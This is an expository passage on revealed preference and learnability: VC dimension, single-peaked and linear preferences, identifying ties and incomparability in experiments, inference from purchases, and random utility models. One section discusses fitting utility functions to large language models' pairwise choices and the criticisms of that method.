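If two rankings of 100 options differ only in the order of two adjacent options, they disagree about one of the 4,950 pairs. An observer who wants to know Ann's exact ranking has to distinguish between them, but one who only wants to predict most of her choices can use either.

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* measures the difficulty of this easier task. It comes from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a prediction rule needs. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, introduce it with a story about a theorist who shows a journal editor an experiment that confirms her theory. The editor suspects that the theory would have fit any answers to the questions she picked. A theory *shatters* a list of questions if, for every possible combination of answers, the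 theory allows a preference that would produce it. The VC dimension is the length of the longest list that the theory shatters. If it is 9, any ten different questions would reassure the editor that the theory could have failed.

For rankings of n options, judged on pairs, the VC dimension is n − 1. We can draw each option as a point and each question as a line between two points. If the lines contain no closed loop, Ann's answers can't form a cycle, so some ranking fits any answers she gives. The longest list without a loop has n − 1 questions, such as a with b, b with c and so on. Any n different pairs contain a loop, and if Ann prefers each option on the loop to the next, no ranking fits her answers.

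A theory is *learnable* if the observer has a method of fitting preferences that predicts well given enough data, whichever preference in the theory is the true one and however often each pair comes up. More exactly, for any ε and δ there is a sample size beyond which, with probability above 1 − δ, the fitted preference mispredicts at most a share ε of new choices from the same source as the sample. Basu and Echenique apply a theorem that a theory is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, given a technical condition that their theories meet. The necessary sample then grows in proportion to (VC + ln(1/δ))/ε, and the observer can use any preference in the theory that rationalizes the sample.

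Suppose the observer wants to predict 90 per cent of Ann's choices among pairs of 100 options, with 95 per cent confidence. The formula gives (99 + 3)/0.1, or about 1,020 random pairs, multiplied by an unspecified constant. To identify her exact ranking from random pairs, the observer would need to see all 99 pairs of options that are adjacent in it, which takes about 25,600 draws on average.

Some theories are too permissive to learn. Suppose Ann's options are all the numbers on a line and she might rank them in any order. An observer can ask her to choose between 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and so on. Every combination of answers fits some ranking, so the VC dimension is infinite, and her earlier answers don't help the observer predict the next one.

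Beigman and Vohra (2006) first put the problem in these terms, for consumers who buy bundles of goods. They found that if the observer assumes only that the consumer prefers more to less, no method can learn to predict purchases, however many the observer has seen. Their proof shows that a counterpart of the VC dimension for predicting quantities is infinite. So even the well-behaved utility function that Afriat's theorem guarantees for past purchases may be little help in predicting the next one.

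Basu and Echenique extend the analysis to bets whose payoff depends on which of several states of the world is the true one. They assume that the agent is indifferent to risk, so under expected utility theory it assigns a probability to each state and takes the bet with the higher average payoff. The VC dimension of this theory equals the number of states, so with ten states, 11 questions are enough to rule out a rigged experiment.

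Two other theories allow for people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Choquet expected utility replaces the probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. Its VC dimension is more than 250 for ten states and more than 180,000 for twenty. In max–min expected utility, the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Its VC dimension is infinite when there are three or more states, so no amount of data guarantees good predictions unless the observer further restricts the distributions the agent may consider.

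Basu and Echenique note that some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension, so counting parameters, though simpler, is not a reliable way to judge a theory. They also caution that their results concern choices from pairs. A choice from a very large set reveals many comparisons at once, which might change the conclusion.

### Assumptions in place of data

An observer who can't collect more choices can rule out some rankings in advance. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as room temperatures from coldest to warmest. Ann's ranking is *single-peaked* if she has a favorite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. She may rank a temperature colder than her favorite above or below one that is warmer than her favorite.

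With n options on a line, there are 2^(n−1) single-peaked rankings. Ann's least favorite option must be at one end of the line, which leaves two possibilities. With that option removed, the worst of the rest must also be at one end, and so on until one option is left. With three options there are four single-peaked rankings, the same four that Healy and Leo obtained by assuming convexity for plates of eggs and bacon. With ten options there are 512, out of 3,628,800 possible rankings.

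The same reasoning lets the observer choose each question based on Ann's earlier answers. The observer asks her to choose between the two ends, removes the one she turns down, and repeats. This takes n − 1 questions, so 100 options need 99 questions, compared with at least 525 if the observer doesn't assume single-peaked preferences. The assumption doesn't shorten a list of pairs fixed in advance. For any two temperatures, there are two single-peaked rankings that differ only in the order of those two, with everything between them ranked higher and everything else ranked lower. Only a question about that pair can distinguish the two rankings, so the list must still include every pair.

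Another common assumption is that utility is a weighted sum of features. Suppose an apartment's utility to Ann is w1 × (floor area) + w2 × (distance from work). The observer has to learn only two weights, however many apartments there are. The ranking depends only on the direction of the pair (w1, w2), which can be treated as a compass bearing. Two apartments tie at two opposite bearings, and the ranking changes only when the bearing crosses a tie. With 100 apartments there are 4,950 pairs of apartments, and so at most 9,900 rankings. The observer can halve the remaining range of bearings with each question and find the whole ranking in 14 questions.

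With d features there are d weights, and the VC dimension is at most d, whatever the number of options. In expected utility, for example, the features are the payoffs in the different states and the weights are the probabilities. Similar results hold for purchases. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* gives efficient methods for predicting what a consumer will buy when prices and the budget change each day, if the consumer's utility is linear in the quantities of goods or is a sum of concave functions, one for each good. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) shows that in the linear case the number of observations has to grow roughly in proportion to d/ε, where d is now the number of goods.

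If the assumption is false, the observer can reach a definite but wrong answer without seeing any sign of the error. Suppose Ann likes iced coffee best, hot coffee next and lukewarm coffee least. An observer who assumes single-peaked preferences first offers her iced or hot. She takes iced, so the observer concludes that she likes hot coffee least. She then takes iced over lukewarm, and the observer settles on the ranking iced, lukewarm, hot. Either answer to the second question would have fit a single-peaked ranking. Only a choice between lukewarm and hot would have exposed the error, and the assumption made that question seem unnecessary.

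A weighted sum can fail in the same way. If Ann chooses tea with milk over plain tea, and tea with lemon over plain tea, then milk and lemon must both have positive weights. The observer therefore predicts that she will choose tea with milk and lemon over plain tea, even if she dislikes the two together. With enough data, the observer can check an assumption by estimating her preference without imposing it. As Chambers and colleagues point out, if the true preference satisfies the assumption, this estimate will still approach a preference that satisfies it.

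### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive design to study large language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked each model about 8,965 of them, or 7 per cent, following a rule of 2n log2(n) pairs for n outcomes. This is about 2.4 times the lower bound of 3,768 questions for finding an exact ranking from error-free answers. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, to estimate the choice probability.

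They began with random pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then added pairs in batches, refitting after each batch and favoring pairs with close fitted utilities whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate utilities than random pairs did. The utilities came from a *Thurstonian model*, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next and follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

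P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a mean and a variance for each outcome, the model has 1,000 parameters.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting which outcome a model would choose more often in randomly selected pairs that they had not used for fitting. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the predictions were right 92.0 per cent of the time. When they fitted utilities to coin tosses instead, the figure was 50.3 per cent. GPT-4o's answers clearly have a structure that a single scale captures well. But an error rate of 8 per cent is about 10,000 of the 124,750 pairs, so the fitted utilities predict most choices without identifying a ranking.

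With fewer outcomes, asking about every pair is practical. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same utility model for 144 scenarios and covered all 10,296 pairs, about five times as many as the 2n log2(n) rule requires.

The main criticism of the method is that it forces a choice between "A" and "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When GPT-4o rated its preferences on a four-point scale without a neutral point, it again favored some countries. When the scale had a fifth, neutral point, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

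Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter in whichever order the outcomes appeared. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a choice probability of one half. They found that averaging also improved the fitted utilities' predictions. This supports averaging, but the same improvement would occur if the model had a weak preference and answered "A" out of habit.

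Averaging doesn't fully answer the criticism about countries, because in that case the forced choices showed a consistent order. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from their forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that valued lives equally would rather save ten people than one. So the forced choices and the neutral ratings can't both reflect one stable preference, and the neutral ratings alone don't show which is mistaken.

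Another criticism is that the utilities may predict only more answers of the same kind. The guarantee in learnability theory covers only new choices from the same source as the sample. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. For each task, a panel of other language models judged which of two entries by the same model was better, one written for an outcome high in that model's fitted ranking and the other for an outcome low in it. The panel did not see the outcomes.

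The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an instruction to try harder won 76.8 per cent against entries written without it, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it. Entries were worse when the same kind of prompt offered a harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiment, cites this result in answer to the objection that the models may have recognized the competition as fictitious. The models' writing therefore responded to some of the outcomes on offer, but not to the differences in utility that the pairwise choices had measured.

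## Ties, incomparable options and continuous choices

From here on, Ann may be indifferent between options, so if she takes an apple over a pear, we learn only that she ranks apples at least as high as pears. Economists call this *partial observability* because the observer sees the option Ann took but not the others she would have accepted just as happily.

Observing more choices doesn't solve this problem. As in the earlier example with three fruits, any step in Ann's ranking might be a tie. A ranking of n options has n − 1 steps, so even after seeing a choice from every pair of ten options, the observer can't distinguish between 2^9, or 512, weak preferences. Larger option sets don't help either, since total indifference is consistent with any choice she makes.

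Choices can reveal a tie. If Ann takes the apple from {apple, pear} and the pear from {apple, pear, peach}, any weak preference that fits her choices must rank each at least as high as the other, so the two are tied. Under partial observability, the observer can therefore prove that Ann is indifferent between two options, but can't prove that she isn't indifferent without assuming something about her preferences.

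Gorno (2019), in *Revealed preference and identification*, gives general conditions for identifying preferences despite partial observability. They concern both the preferences that the observer admits and the decision problems that the agent faces. Both matter because two admissible preferences may share a best option in every option set that Ann faces. She might then always choose a shared best option, and her choices would fit both preferences. The observer can be sure of telling the two apart only if Ann faces some option set in which no option is best under both.

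Total indifference fails this requirement against every other preference, because it makes every option one of the best. Any preference with a tie also fails it against the same preference with the tie broken. With finitely many options, the observer must therefore exclude one preference from each such pair in advance, for example by excluding all preferences with ties.

Ignoring ties can lead to bad decisions. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, imagines an island whose only pizza chef wants to make just one kind of pizza. Half of the islanders like vegetarian and four-cheese pizza equally and ham less. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and vegetarian less. Four-cheese pizza would suit everyone. But if 40 of 100 customers happen to order vegetarian, 30 ham and 30 four-cheese, a chef who keeps the most popular pizza will keep the vegetarian one, which half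 of the islanders like least.

### Indifference and incomparability

Ann may also be unable to compare two options, as in Border's example of a choice between holidays in Cork and Ayr. Her preference is then *incomplete*. The partial order in the earlier sections had gaps because the observer hadn't seen enough choices, whereas here the gap is in Ann's own preference.

Philosophers distinguish incomparability from indifference with a *small-improvement test*. Suppose Ann prefers a trip to Cork with £10 of spending money to the same trip without it. If she is indifferent between Cork without the money and a trip to Ayr, she must prefer Cork with the £10 to Ayr. If she can't compare the two trips, adding £10 to the Cork trip may not help her decide.

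We can't tell the two cases apart from a single choice between Cork and Ayr, because Ann might take either holiday in both cases. One choice from each of the three pairs helps only slightly. Given that she takes Cork-plus over Cork, the other two pairs allow four combinations of choices, and a weak preference fits all of them except Cork over Ayr together with Ayr over Cork-plus. If she picks at random whenever she can't compare two options, that combination occurs one time in four.

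The test works better if the observer can see every option Ann would accept. Suppose she accepts any option to which she doesn't strictly prefer another available one. Her answers would then be as follows, if the extra £10 doesn't help her compare Cork with Ayr:

| Option set | Accepts, if Cork and Ayr tie | Accepts, if she can't compare them |
|---|---|---|
| {Cork, Ayr} | both | both |
| {Cork, Cork-plus} | Cork-plus | Cork-plus |
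| {Ayr, Cork-plus} | Cork-plus | both |
| {Cork, Ayr, Cork-plus} | Cork-plus | Ayr and Cork-plus |

*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) summarizes a criterion for classifying such answers that Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed in 2006. Ann can be indifferent between two options only if she accepts both or rejects both whenever both are available. She can't compare them if she accepts the first and rejects the second in one option set, but accepts the second in another set that contains both. In the right-hand column, she accepts Ayr and rejects Cork when all three holidays are available, yet she accepts Cork from {Cork, Ayr}, so she can't compare them. The criterion requires two different option sets that contain both Cork and Ayr. Only one of those can be a pair, so the observer also needs a larger set.

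Accepting two options together doesn't prove indifference. Ann accepts Ayr and Cork-plus together in both sets that contain them, but she can't be indifferent between them, because she would then have to prefer Ayr to Cork. Eliaz and Ok avoid some mistakes of this kind by assuming that preferences are *regular*, which means that if Ann can't compare two options, there is a third that she can't compare with one of them but strictly ranks against the other. This assumption matters because, as Gerasimou notes, replacing every tie with incomparability wouldn't change which options she accepts. He also finds that, among incomplete preferences that include a tie, none of the three possible with three options are regular, compared with 54 of the 85 possible with four options and about 83 per cent of those possible with seven.

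The small-improvement test can also fail because people may not notice small differences in value, an idea that Duncan Luce developed in 1956. Suppose Cork has a utility of 0, Ayr of 1 and Cork-plus of 1.5, and Ann notices only differences larger than 1.2. She notices no difference in value between Ayr and either version of Cork, but she does notice that Cork-plus is better than Cork. She would give the same answers as in the right-hand column, even though each option has a definite utility.

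The observer gets clearer evidence by letting Ann postpone her choice. Suppose she accepts an option only if she ranks it at least as high as everything else available, and otherwise postpones. If Cork and Ayr tie, she accepts both. If she can't compare them, she postpones. The observer therefore no longer needs regularity to tell a tie from incomparability, but must assume that Ann postpones only because she can't compare the options, not to avoid effort or wait for more information.

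### Experiments that allow several answers

Gerasimou tested these ideas on 282 people at a laboratory in St Andrews. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Every subject saw the same 50 option sets: all 15 sets of two options, all 20 sets of three and all 15 sets of four. Subjects could name as many options as they liked from each set, and half of them could also answer "I'm not choosing now". The analysis leaves out nine people who always named every option or always postponed choosing.

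At the end, each subject saw one randomly selected option set again and made a final choice from it, unless they had earlier named everything in it. The size of the cash payment depended on the earlier answer:

| Earlier answer | Gift cards received | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Named some options and now takes one of them | the one taken | £2.40 |
| Named some options and now takes another | the one taken | £1.20 |
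| Named every option | one drawn at random | £2.40 |
| Postponed | the one taken now | £2.10 |

Gerasimou compared each subject's answers with three models. In the first, the subject maximizes a complete weak preference. In the second, the preference may be incomplete, and the subject accepts every option that no other option beats. In the third, the preference may also be incomplete, but the subject postpones unless some option is at least as good as all the others. He measured fit by how far the subject's 50 answers were from the best-fitting version of each model, and counted partly correct answers as smaller errors. For instance, if a model predicts that the subject will name a and b, naming only a counts as half an error.

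The latest figures come from the archived data for *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou 2026). About 55 per cent of subjects fit one of the three models well. A complete weak preference fits 33 per cent best, and an incomplete preference fits 22 per cent best. Most of the estimated preferences include ties, and many of the incomplete ones contain both ties and incomparable options. The other 45 per cent fit none of the models well, so richer answers don't always reveal a stable preference.

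In an earlier analysis, Gerasimou found that 100 of the 138 analyzed subjects who couldn't postpone choosing would fit a strict or weak preference if he removed at most 15 of each person's 50 answers. None of 10,000 simulated subjects who answered at random would fit with fewer than 25 removed. For 83 per cent of the 100 real subjects, the best-fitting preferences included at least one tie.

The payments discourage subjects from naming every option unless they are indifferent between them all, but don't penalize every inaccurate answer. Someone who names a favorite and a worse option, but leaves out at least one other, can still take the favorite at the end and keep the full £2.40. With only two options, naming both leaves the outcome to chance.

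The answers suggest that this difference mattered. Subjects who couldn't postpone named both options in 16 per cent of the sets of two. A set of three contains three pairs, so if these subjects had always named all their best options, the average set of three would have contained about 0.5 tied pairs. But they named two options in 47 per cent of the sets of three, which implies at least one tied pair in each, and all three in 7 per cent, which implies three tied pairs in each. Together, these answers imply about 0.7 tied pairs per set. So some subjects probably either named options that weren't among their best when they had three to choose from, or failed to report ties when they had only two. Mistakes could also account for part of the gap.

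In an earlier experiment, Miguel Costa-Gomes, Carlos Cueva and Gerasimou also let people postpone a choice at a cost. They report in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) that most subjects who postponed departed from utility maximization mainly by postponing, rather than by choosing inconsistently. An incomplete preference fitted most of these subjects better than a complete one.

Bouacida instead pays people to report ties. Subjects name as many options as they want and receive one of them at random. They also earn a bonus proportional to the share of the option set they name. If two options are tied for Ann's best, she should name both, since she likes them equally and naming both earns her a larger bonus. But the bonus may also lead her to name an option that is only slightly worse than her best. Without a bonus, she has no reason to name a worse option, but also no reason to name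 more than one of her best.

Bouacida therefore asks about each set twice, with and without the bonus. The answer with the bonus should include all of Ann's best options and perhaps some others, while the answer without it should include only best options, though perhaps not all of them. If the two answers are the same, they identify her best options exactly. If they differ, they give an upper and a lower bound on the set of her best options.

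In the experiment, 214 subjects chose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and memory. They answered for all 11 sets of two or more tasks, once with no bonus and once with a maximum bonus of one cent. Together, the answers identified the best options in every set for 18 per cent of subjects and gave bounds on them for another 40 per cent. For most of the rest, the answers were inconsistent with the method in only one or two sets, possibly by mistake. Ties were common, as 54 per cent of answers named more than one task. Subjects with more information about the tasks reported fewer ties, but ties were still common among those who had practiced the tasks first.

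Allowing ties did not make people's choices look more consistent overall. With the bonus, 40 per cent of subjects gave answers that satisfied the weak axiom, compared with 57 per cent in a group who had to name exactly one task. The axiom is harder to satisfy for people who name several options, because every option they leave out counts as worse. The figure was 97 per cent among subjects whose best options Bouacida fully identified, but these subjects had given the same answers twice, so they were probably more careful than average.

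This method assumes that people don't care about the random draw itself, which may be false. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) attribute deliberate randomization to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Someone who hedges prefers the mixture to either option alone. In their experiment on choices under uncertainty, they treat answers as evidence of incompleteness only if none of a wide range of complete preferences could explain them. Bouacida's subjects couldn't postpone choosing, so his results don't separate indifference from incomparability.

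An observer can also detect ties from repeated choices, without special payments. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, count an option as one of Ann's best if she chooses it at least some fraction λ as often as the option she chooses most. Suppose she chooses an apple 60 per cent of the time, a pear 30 per cent and a peach 10 per cent. If λ is 0.5, the apple and the pear count as tied for best. If λ is 0.6, only the apple counts as best. The observer has to choose λ and assume that Ann switches because she is indifferent, not because her tastes change or she makes random errors.

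### Bounds from a shopper's purchases

A shopper can choose among infinitely many bundles of goods, so an observer can't see a choice from every pair. Purchases are still informative if the observer assumes that the shopper always prefers more. Suppose Ann makes these three purchases and spends her whole budget each time:

| Purchase | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Budget | Apples bought | Pears bought |
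|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 | $10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | $1 | $3 | $12 | 6 | 2 |
| C | $2 | $1 | $17 | 3 | 11 |

When Ann bought bundle A, she could have bought bundle B for $8 and spent her remaining $2 on more fruit, which would have been better than B alone. She chose A instead, so she must strictly prefer A to B. The assumption that more is better therefore lets the observer infer a strict preference from a choice.

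When she bought B, she could have bought 11 apples and no pears for $11, so she prefers B to that bundle. She therefore prefers A to it too, although she couldn't have afforded 11 apples when she bought A. When she bought C, bundle A would have cost only $15, so she prefers C to A. She also prefers any bundle to A if it has at least as much of both fruits as C.

These comparisons limit where the *indifference curve* through A can lie. This curve joins all the bundles on a graph that Ann likes exactly as much as A. It must pass above every bundle known to be worse than A and below every bundle known to be better. Varian used such bounds to work out what a finite list of purchases implies about a consumer's preferences.

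The bounds leave a gap, where the observer can't tell from the three purchases how Ann ranks a bundle against A. One such bundle is four apples and eight pears. It has fewer apples than A but more pears, and when Ann bought A it would have cost $12, which was more than she had. The observer could fill this gap by assuming that her preferences are convex. The bundle is halfway between A and C, so it would then have to be at least as good as A, the worse of the two. The gap should shrink as more purchases come in, but whether it disappears depends on what the observer assumes about her preferences.

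### Fitted preferences can drift towards indifference

An observer who offers Ann pairs of options, such as bundles, lotteries or amounts of money, faces a similar problem. Even if the pairs offered eventually come as close as we like to every possible pair, a preference that fits all her answers so far may not approach her true one as she answers more questions.

*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives an example in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the agent prefers higher numbers. The observer assumes that the preference is *continuous*, meaning that if the agent strictly prefers one option to another, they still do after a small enough change in either. Suppose the observer asks about every pair of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, one pair at a time. All the answers together would imply that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any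 finite number of answers, some continuous preference that fits them ranks 0 strictly above 1, because it can change sharply between 0 and the lowest number asked about, and between the highest number asked about and 1.

They also show that, whatever the agent's true preference, the fitted preferences may approach total indifference. For example, a utility curve can pass through points that fit Ann's choices so far, swing all the way up and all the way down in each gap between neighboring points, and still fit every choice. As the observer asks more questions, the gaps get narrower, and any two numbers soon have others very close to them whose utilities are in the opposite order. In the limit, every number therefore seems at least as good as every other.

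Asking Ann to name all her best options wouldn't prevent this. The observer has assumed only that her preference is continuous, so the fitted curves can still swing between the points. This can happen even when each curve ranks every option she chose strictly above the one she rejected, so the problem isn't only that the observer might mistake a strict preference for a tie.

Assuming that more is better rules out these swings. Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, give a short proof for bundles of goods. Suppose Ann strictly prefers bundle x to bundle y. By continuity, she would still prefer a bundle x′ with slightly less of everything than x to a bundle y′ with slightly more of everything than y. The questions eventually include such a pair, and she chooses x′ over y′. Every admissible preference that fits this choice ranks x′ above y′.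 Since more is better, it also ranks x above x′ and y′ above y, so it ranks x above y.

If Ann prefers one of two bundles to the other, the observer will therefore learn which after finitely many questions. But no fixed number of questions is enough for every pair, because some pairs will always be too close in value for that many questions to distinguish.

The assumption that more is better also has a counterpart for lotteries over money. If, for every amount, one lottery gives at least as high a chance as another of winning that amount or more, the observer can assume that Ann likes it at least as much. Chambers and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for prizes such as school places, because everyone would have to agree on which schools are better. They also find that, under their conditions, any preference that fits the choices approaches the true one, but a fitted utility function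 approaches the true utility function only if the observer selects it carefully.

In later work, Chambers and colleagues replace the assumption that more is better with a weaker condition called *local strictness*. It requires that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as we like to x and y, with the one near x strictly better than the one near y. Total indifference violates it, but a preference with ordinary indifference curves satisfies it, since moving slightly off a curve breaks the tie.

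Observers can also use local strictness to identify preferences that include ties. Suppose x is at least as good as y under one admissible preference but strictly worse under another. By local strictness, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′ under the first preference. If they are close enough, x′ is still strictly worse than y′ under the second preference, by continuity. Ann's choice between x′ and y′ therefore rules out one of the two preferences.

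### Lipschitz and convex preferences

An observer can't make a shopper choose between two particular bundles, so the proof for pairs doesn't carry over directly to purchases. To show that Ann prefers x to y, the observer may need a chain of purchases in which she could have afforded each bundle when she bought the one before it. Malhotra and colleagues prove that such a chain exists after finitely many purchases if her preference is continuous, strictly convex and Lipschitz, she always prefers more, and the observed prices come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of prices relative to her budget. The observer can then also predict what she will buy at new prices to any desired accuracy.

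The *Lipschitz* condition limits how unevenly indifference curves can be spaced. Within a bounded region, the gap between two nearby curves at one point can be at most a fixed multiple of the gap at any other point. Without this condition, two different preferences may lead to exactly the same purchases at all prices and budgets. Chambers and colleagues cite an example by Lloyd Shapley, and note that choices between pairs of bundles would distinguish the two preferences.

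Malhotra and colleagues find it surprising that the proof needs the Lipschitz condition, because no finite number of purchases could show whether it holds. The observer may therefore have to assume it. The researchers also extend the approach to whole markets, where the observer sees only what each person owned before trading and the prices at which supply met demand. If any two different combinations of people's preferences produce different market demand, enough of these observations reveal which of any two bundles each person prefers, unless they like both equally.

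Afriat's theorem implies that ordinary purchases also cannot test convexity, but other choices can refute it. Suppose Ann takes ten apples over a bundle of six apples and six pears, and on another occasion takes ten pears over the same bundle. If her preferences are convex, five apples and five pears must be at least as good as the worse of ten apples and ten pears, and so at least as good as six of each. But if she prefers more to less, six of each must be better than five of each. Her choices are therefore consistent with preferring more to less, but not with also having convex preferences.

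In a shop with fixed prices, Ann couldn't make both choices without contradicting herself. If she spends her whole budget on ten apples when she could have afforded six of each fruit, an apple must cost at least one and a half times as much as a pear, so she could also have afforded ten pears with money to spare. By the same reasoning, if she spends her whole budget on ten pears when she could have afforded six of each, she could also have afforded ten apples with money to spare. Her two choices would therefore reveal opposite strict preferences between ten apples and ten pears.

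Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, generalize this point. They call an option set *co-convex* if any mixture of bundles outside the set is also outside it. Ordinary budgets have this property, since a mixture of two bundles that Ann can't afford also costs too much. If all the option sets are co-convex, any choices that fit a preference for more also fit a convex one, even if the observer sees infinitely many choices. Some bulk discounts keep budgets co-convex. But if a good gets more expensive as Ann buys more of it, she may be able to afford a mixture of two bundles but neither bundle itself, and her choices can then violate convexity.

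Quah and Tang also provide a test for convexity. The observer starts with a group of options and supposes that Ann likes one of them least. If her preference is convex, every mixture of the group is at least as good as that option, and so is anything she ranks at least as high as one of those mixtures. The observer lists these options and keeps extending the list by the same two steps. If every option in the original group is strictly better than something on the list, no convex preference fits, because the least-liked option would have to be better than something at least as good as itself.

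In the fruit example, the original group can be just the bundle with six of each fruit. The observer adds the bundle of ten apples and the bundle of ten pears, because Ann chose each of them over the original bundle, and then adds their mixture, five of each. Since six of each is strictly better than five of each, the test fails. Checking every group would be impractical, because 20 options form about a million groups. Quah and Tang show that at most 20 checks are enough if the observer has evidence that 20 options are each strictly better than something else.

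## Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

If Ann takes an apple from {apple, pear} on Monday and a pear from the same bowl on Tuesday, she may have made a mistake, she may be indifferent between the two, or her tastes may have changed overnight. In a random utility model, tastes change in this way, and each choice is the best available option under a ranking drawn from a fixed distribution. From here on, the rankings again have no ties. Suppose Ann has the ranking apple, pear, peach on 60 per cent of days and pear, apple, peach on the other 40 per cent. She then takes the apple from {apple, pear} with probability 0.6, although she has a definite ranking each day.

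For a crowd of people with fixed rankings, the distribution gives the share of people with each ranking. The mathematics is the same as for a single agent whose ranking varies between occasions, and an observer can tell the two cases apart only if they can link several choices to the same person.

The observer has to identify a probability distribution over rankings, instead of a single ranking, from choice probabilities. The probability of choosing x from an option set A is the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in A. The distribution must be the same for every option set, because otherwise the observer could explain any choice probabilities by supposing that tastes change with the option set.

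With n options there are 2^n − n − 1 option sets with at least two members, because the empty set and the n single options offer no choice. That makes 11 sets for four options, 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty. The observer also needs many choices from each set to estimate the probabilities, so a complete experiment soon becomes impractical. We will suppose anyway that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities for every option set. With four or more options, even this may not identify the distribution.

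### Three options

With three options it does. Suppose a crowd makes these choices:

| Option set | Take a | Take b | Take c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| {a, b} | 45% | 55% | |
| {a, c} | 60% | | 40% |
| {b, c} | | 60% | 40% |

When c is missing, the share taking a rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Everyone who took a from the full set still takes it, so the extra 5 per cent are people who like c best and a second. Their ranking is cab. The same subtraction gives the share of every other ranking:

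| Ranking | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| abc | b from {b, c}, less b from {a, b, c} | 60 − 30 = 30% |
| acb | c from {b, c}, less c from {a, b, c} | 40 − 30 = 10% |
| bac | a from {a, c}, less a from {a, b, c} | 60 − 40 = 20% |
| bca | c from {a, c}, less c from {a, b, c} | 40 − 30 = 10% |
| cab | a from {a, b}, less a from {a, b, c} | 45 − 40 = 5% |
| cba | b from {a, b}, less b from {a, b, c} | 55 − 30 = 25% |

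Any distribution that fits the choices must have these six shares, so it is unique.

The subtraction also tests the model. If only 35 per cent took a from {a, b}, the share of cab would have to be minus 5 per cent, so no distribution would fit. The model therefore requires that removing an option never lowers the share choosing another, a condition called *regularity*. With three options, this is the only condition the choices must meet, because the six differences always add up to 100 per cent.

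### Block–Marschak sums

With more options, the observer has to keep track of what happens when several options go missing at once. The *Block–Marschak sums*, which bear the names of H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, do this by adding and subtracting choice probabilities. Take four options and start with the people who choose b from {b, c}. Some of them would still choose b if a were available, and some would still choose b if d were available. We subtract both groups. But we have then subtracted twice the people who would choose b even from the full set, so we add them back once:

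P(b from {b, c}) − P(b from {a, b, c}) − P(b from {b, c, d}) + P(b from {a, b, c, d}).

The people who remain rank b above c but below both a and d. The sum is therefore the combined share of the rankings adbc and dabc.

In general, the sum for an option x and a set A that contains it is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x from B),

where the sum runs over A and every larger set B that contains A, and |A| is the number of options in A. It measures the share of rankings that put everything outside A above x and everything else in A below x. Put another way, these are the rankings that lead someone to choose x from A but not from any larger set that contains A.

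If a random utility model is correct, each sum is a share of the population, so none can be negative. This is a stronger requirement than regularity. Suppose 20 per cent choose b from the full set, 40 per cent choose it from {a, b, c}, 40 per cent from {b, c, d} and 50 per cent from {b, c}. The share of b rises with each removal, as regularity requires, but the sum is 50 − 40 − 40 + 20 = −10 per cent. Under the model, 40 + 40 − 20 = 60 per cent of the population would choose b from at least one of the two triples, and all of them would choose it from {b, c}, but only 50 per cent do.

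Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the converse also holds, so some distribution over rankings fits the choice probabilities if and only if all the Block–Marschak sums are non-negative (recounted in Colonius, 2020, *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*).

### Why non-negative sums are enough

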